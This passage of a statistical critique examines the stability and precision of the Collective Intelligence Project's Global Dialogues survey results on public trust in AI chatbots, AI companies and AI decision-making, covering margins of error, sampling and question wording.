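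To test the stronger claim, CIP would have to ask about specific rules and recruit many more people in each region. About 385 respondents per region would reduce the margin of error to 5 points. Across the UN's 22 regions, that is nearly 8,500 people, more than all seven rounds of the 2025 Index combined. If Central Asia were sampled in proportion to its population, pooling the seven rounds would give it only about 75 respondents and a margin of error of about 11 points. Pooling would also work only for questions that CIP asked in every round. It would be cheaper to choose four or five regions in advance, recruit 400 people in each, and ask which rules they could accept even if they would prefer another.

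## How stable the answers were from round to round

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) repeats some questions to track opinion over time. The answers can be stable in three senses. The percentage of people giving each answer can stay the same from round to round, individuals can keep the same view, or people can give the same answer even when the wording changes.

A survey's overall result can stay the same from round to round even if many people change their answers, or if offering different answer options would change the result. Suppose 380 of 1,000 people agree in March that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. If 100 of them no longer agree by August and 100 others now do, the result is still 38%, although a fifth of the 1,000 have changed their answers. The result might also be quite different in both months if the question had no "neither agree nor disagree"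 option.

### New respondents each time

The 2025 Global Dialogues can show whether overall percentages changed from round to round, but not whether individuals kept their views. Hadfield and Konya call the project a longitudinal survey, a term that often means going back to the same people. But Prolific recruits about 1,000 people for each round, and the Collective Intelligence Project listed "longitudinal panels" among its plans for 2026.

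Some people may have taken part more than once. Neither Banks, who describes the recruitment in detail, nor Hadfield and Konya mention a rule against it. It is most likely in regions where Prolific has few members, because places go to whoever applies first. CIP's open data could show whether it happened if each person keeps the same identifier from round to round.

A moderate number of returning respondents would hardly affect the overall percentages. If a fifth of respondents came back and mostly gave similar answers, the margin of error on a change between two rounds would fall only from about 4.2 to 3.9 percentage points. In a small region, the same few people answering again could make opinion look much steadier than it is.

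### The tracking questions

In its project announcement, *Global Dialogues*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) promised to ask a core set of questions in every round. But its published results on trust in chatbots and the question about better decisions combine only GD3, GD4 and GD6, so CIP either didn't ask these questions in GD5 or left out the answers.

The table gives the overall percentages that come from a particular round. "Asked" means the round included the question but CIP's summaries give no overall figure for it. GD1, GD2, GD5 and GD7 have no columns because no published figure clearly comes from those rounds.

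| Question | GD3 | GD4 | GD6 | GD8 | GD9 | Several rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI chatbots | asked | 58% | asked | – | – | 50% (three rounds), 55% (2025 Index) |
| Trust in AI companies | probably asked | 35% | asked | asked | – | about 34% (2025 Index) |
| Trust in elected representatives | – | 28% | asked | – | – | – |
| AI could make better decisions than representatives | 35–41% (calculated below) | 38% | 38% | 38% | 36.6% | 38% (three rounds), 37% (2025 Index) |
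| Using AI for emotional support at least weekly | – | 43% | – | – | – | 43% (2025 Index) |
| Using AI for emotional support daily | – | 15% | – | – | – | 15% (2025 Index) |

Only the question about better decisions has figures for more than one round. The 2025 Index gives the same percentages for emotional support as GD4, so it may repeat that round's results.

Banks adds figures from what he calls the first three conversations: 58% trusted chatbots, 30% trusted elected representatives, and nearly half used AI for emotional support every week. If he means GD1 to GD3, all three results were about the same before GD4 as in it. That would cast doubt on CIP's claim that AI became "emotional infrastructure" in less than a year, because weekly use would have been at least as common before GD4. But Banks may be counting from the public launch in February 2025, in which case his three rounds could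 include GD4 and his figures could come from it.

Banks's 58% also makes CIP's combined figure of 50% harder to believe. If 58% of respondents trusted chatbots in both GD3 and GD4, the figure for GD6 must have been about 34% for the three rounds to average 50%. That would be a fall of 24 points in three months, to roughly the level of trust in AI companies. Yet CIP ranked chatbots second only to family doctors in GD6. A difference in how CIP calculated the 50% seems more likely than a collapse in trust.

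### Did support for AI decisions rise?

In a footnote to its post on GD6, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wrote that the finding on the better-decisions question "has held steady in each of our Global Dialogue rounds". But in its snapshot of trust, CIP wrote that slightly more people agreed in each of three rounds between March and August 2025.

Both could be true of the percentages themselves. The results for GD4, GD6 and the three rounds combined all round to 38%, so the GD3 result must have been between about 35% and 41%. Agreement could have gone from 37.5% to 37.9% to 38.4%, for example. The rise from GD4 to GD6 was at most one point, and the rise from GD3 to GD6 at most about three.

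A three-point rise between two rounds of this size could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. The steady rise across three rounds is also weak evidence of a real change, because the results would come out in rising order one time in six even if opinion hadn't changed at all.

The mix of respondents also changed. Hadfield and Konya score GD3 at 0.886 and GD6 at 0.802 for balance between continents on the Global Representativeness Index, so at least 8% of the places in the sample, or more than 80 people, must have gone to different continents in the two rounds. If agreement was 20 points higher on the continents that gained places than on those that lost them, then even if nobody changed their mind, this shift would raise the overall figure by 1.7 points.

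"Held steady" is therefore the better description, but it means only that no large change occurred. The observed difference between GD4 and GD6 was less than a point, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so true agreement could have risen or fallen by up to about 5 points.

The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 gives 58% for this question, which may be a mix-up with trust in chatbots. It may also be the share after leaving out undecided respondents. In GD8, 38% agreed, 28% disagreed and the rest did neither, so 58% of those who took a side agreed. If answers in 2025 divided in a similar way, leaving out the undecided would give about the same figure. A real jump of 20 points is unlikely, because 38% agreed in both GD6 and GD8.

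### The smallest change the rounds could detect

When 38% of *n* randomly chosen people agree with a statement, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / *n*). The margin for the difference between two rounds of equal size is about 1.4 times as large, because chance affects both results.

The table applies this to a typical round of 1,050 respondents and to an effective sample of 189, Hadfield and Konya's average after weighting by country, gender and age. The last row gives a stricter threshold, the size of real change needed for the two rounds to show a statistically significant difference four times out of five.

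| For a result of about 38% | 1,050 independent respondents | Effective sample of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error in one round | 3 points | 7 points |
| Margin of error on the difference between two rounds | 4 points | 10 points |
| Real change that two rounds would usually detect | 6 points | 14 points |

The first column applies to change among the kind of people who join the panel, and the second to change in the world's population, as far as weighting can correct the sample. Without the coverage factor that Hadfield and Konya apply, the effective sample would be about 350, and the margin on a difference would be 7 points instead of 10. Precision also varies by round, with effective samples ranging from 136 in GD2 to 233 in GD4.

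Public trust rarely moves by 6 points in a few months, let alone 14. For comparison, in the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide in the year to 2026, as part of a fall in trust across nearly every kind of institution (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*). Edelman can measure such a small change because it surveys far more people, 33,000 in 28 countries (DiResta, 2026, *Crisis of Trust 2026*). Comparing two Global Dialogues would detect a 3-point fall in trust in AI companies only about three times in ten, even if weighting didn't reduce their precision.

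CIP would need about 4,100 respondents per round to detect a 3-point change four times out of five. The panels it planned for 2026 could be cheaper. When the same people answer twice, their lasting differences of opinion don't add noise to the comparison. If the correlation between their first and second answers were 0.6, the margin of error on a change among 1,050 people would fall from about 4 points to 2.6. A panel would also show how many people had changed their minds in each direction. But some members would drop out, and the rest might become unusually well informed about AI from answering so many questions about it.

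CIP may already have the data for a simpler check. Its snapshot of trust dates both GD4 and GD5 to May 2025. If the dates are right, opinion had almost no time to change between the two rounds, so differences in the answers to any questions they shared would show how much results vary because of chance and the mix of respondents.

### Steady answers can still be wrong

Repeating the survey reduces the error due to chance but can't reveal an error that every round shares. For example, if Prolific's members always trust chatbots ten points more than their neighbours do, every round will overstate trust by ten points, and the results will still look stable.

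An imperfect panel is still useful for tracking changes in opinion, provided that its bias stays the same. If measured trust is ten points too high in both March and August, the difference between the two months is still correct.

That may not hold for AI, because panel members began using it earlier than most people. If millions of people in Nigeria and Bangladesh tried a chatbot for the first time and came to trust it, trust would rise in the population but could stay level in a panel whose members had tried chatbots two years before. The series could also show a change specific to the panel, for instance if online workers turned against AI companies because AI was taking over their paid tasks.

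### The same opinion in different words

In US surveys about AI, changing the wording tends to change the percentages but not whether negative views outnumber positive ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, and negative views were more common in all five. When a survey offered a middle answer, many people chose it, including 37% in a Pew survey. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

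This suggests giving more weight to the order of answers in the Global Dialogues than to their exact levels. The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies appears in every version of CIP's figures, but CIP uses a different standard for each, so even this order hasn't been properly tested against changes in wording. The level of support for AI decisions is less stable, since leaving out the middle answer could turn a 38% minority into a 58% majority.

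CIP's descriptions of the better-decisions question also vary, comparing AI with "government representatives", "elected representatives" or "local elected representatives". These may be loose paraphrases of one question, in which case the comparison between rounds is sound. But if the questionnaire changed, the wording could account for part of any difference, since people may think better of their mayor than of their parliament.

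CIP and Project Liberty word a well-known companionship result differently. CIP reports that 54% find AI companions acceptable for lonely people, but Project Liberty reports that 54% find *romantic* AI companions acceptable for lonely people. Only 17% accept AI romance in general. If Project Liberty's wording is right, mentioning loneliness roughly triples approval of much the same thing. If CIP's wording is right, the gap between 54% and 17% could also reflect the difference between companionship and romance.

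### Results from 2026

Public discussion still relies mostly on the 2025 figures. CleanTechnica, for example, quoted them in August 2026 without any newer results. But CIP has published some findings from GD8 and GD9, and it repeated the question about better decisions in both rounds. Agreement was 38% in GD8 and 36.6% in GD9. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign of a change since 2025.

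The other trust questions are harder to follow into 2026. In GD8, 27% trusted their government to do what is right, close to the 28% in GD4 who trusted elected representatives to act in their best interests. But the two questions were about different institutions and used different standards of trust, so the similar figures don't show that trust held steady. CIP has not published a GD8 percentage for trust in AI companies, which was 35% in GD4. It has also published no GD8 or GD9 figures for trust in chatbots or for emotional support, so it is unknown whether any of these have changed since 2025.

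### Findings from a single round

Many of the most quoted results come from a round's special theme, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has not published a second measurement of them. CIP has confirmed that the findings in its post on GD6 came from that round alone. The GD4 results on children, older people and regions appear in an article about that round, and the article combines several rounds only for its trust figures.

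| Round | Findings without a published repeat |
|---|---|
| GD4 | 54% accept AI companions for lonely people, 17% accept AI romance and 11% would consider it |
| GD4 | Three in ten have thought their chatbot might be self-aware |
| GD4 | Lonelier respondents are more open to AI companionship and to more intimate relationships with AI |
| GD4 (apparently) | 87.4% fear that children will become emotionally dependent, and 12.6% see more risk than benefit in AI for a lonely older person |
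| GD4 (apparently) | Agreement on AI's effect on relationships ranges from 13% to 88% between regions |
| GD6 | About 80% want AI to ask before acting in high-stakes settings |
| GD6 | 94% of daily work users want human help after an error, and about 75% of respondents call automatic refunds very important |
| GD6 | Just over 5% have used AI for civic or community organising |
| GD9 | 49.7% want people to make community decisions themselves, with AI helping them to understand the issues |

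A result from one round can still be reliable. The share of respondents who want AI to ask first, 80%, is too far above 50% to be due to chance. But they answered when hardly anyone had let an AI agent handle money, and they may feel differently after a year of approving its payments. The result for AI romance could also change as more people meet someone who has an AI partner.

The 2025 Index also describes some results as trends without giving an earlier figure. It reports that 55% "now believe" AI will make good jobs less available, and that optimism about community well-being "remains resilient", with 53% expecting AI to improve it and 23% expecting it to make things worse. Similarly, *How the World Lives with AI* reports that more people are using AI at work. The Index page instead reports that 75% of employees are expected to use it. That wording is safer because the 2025 figure doesn't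 show how many faced this expectation the year before.
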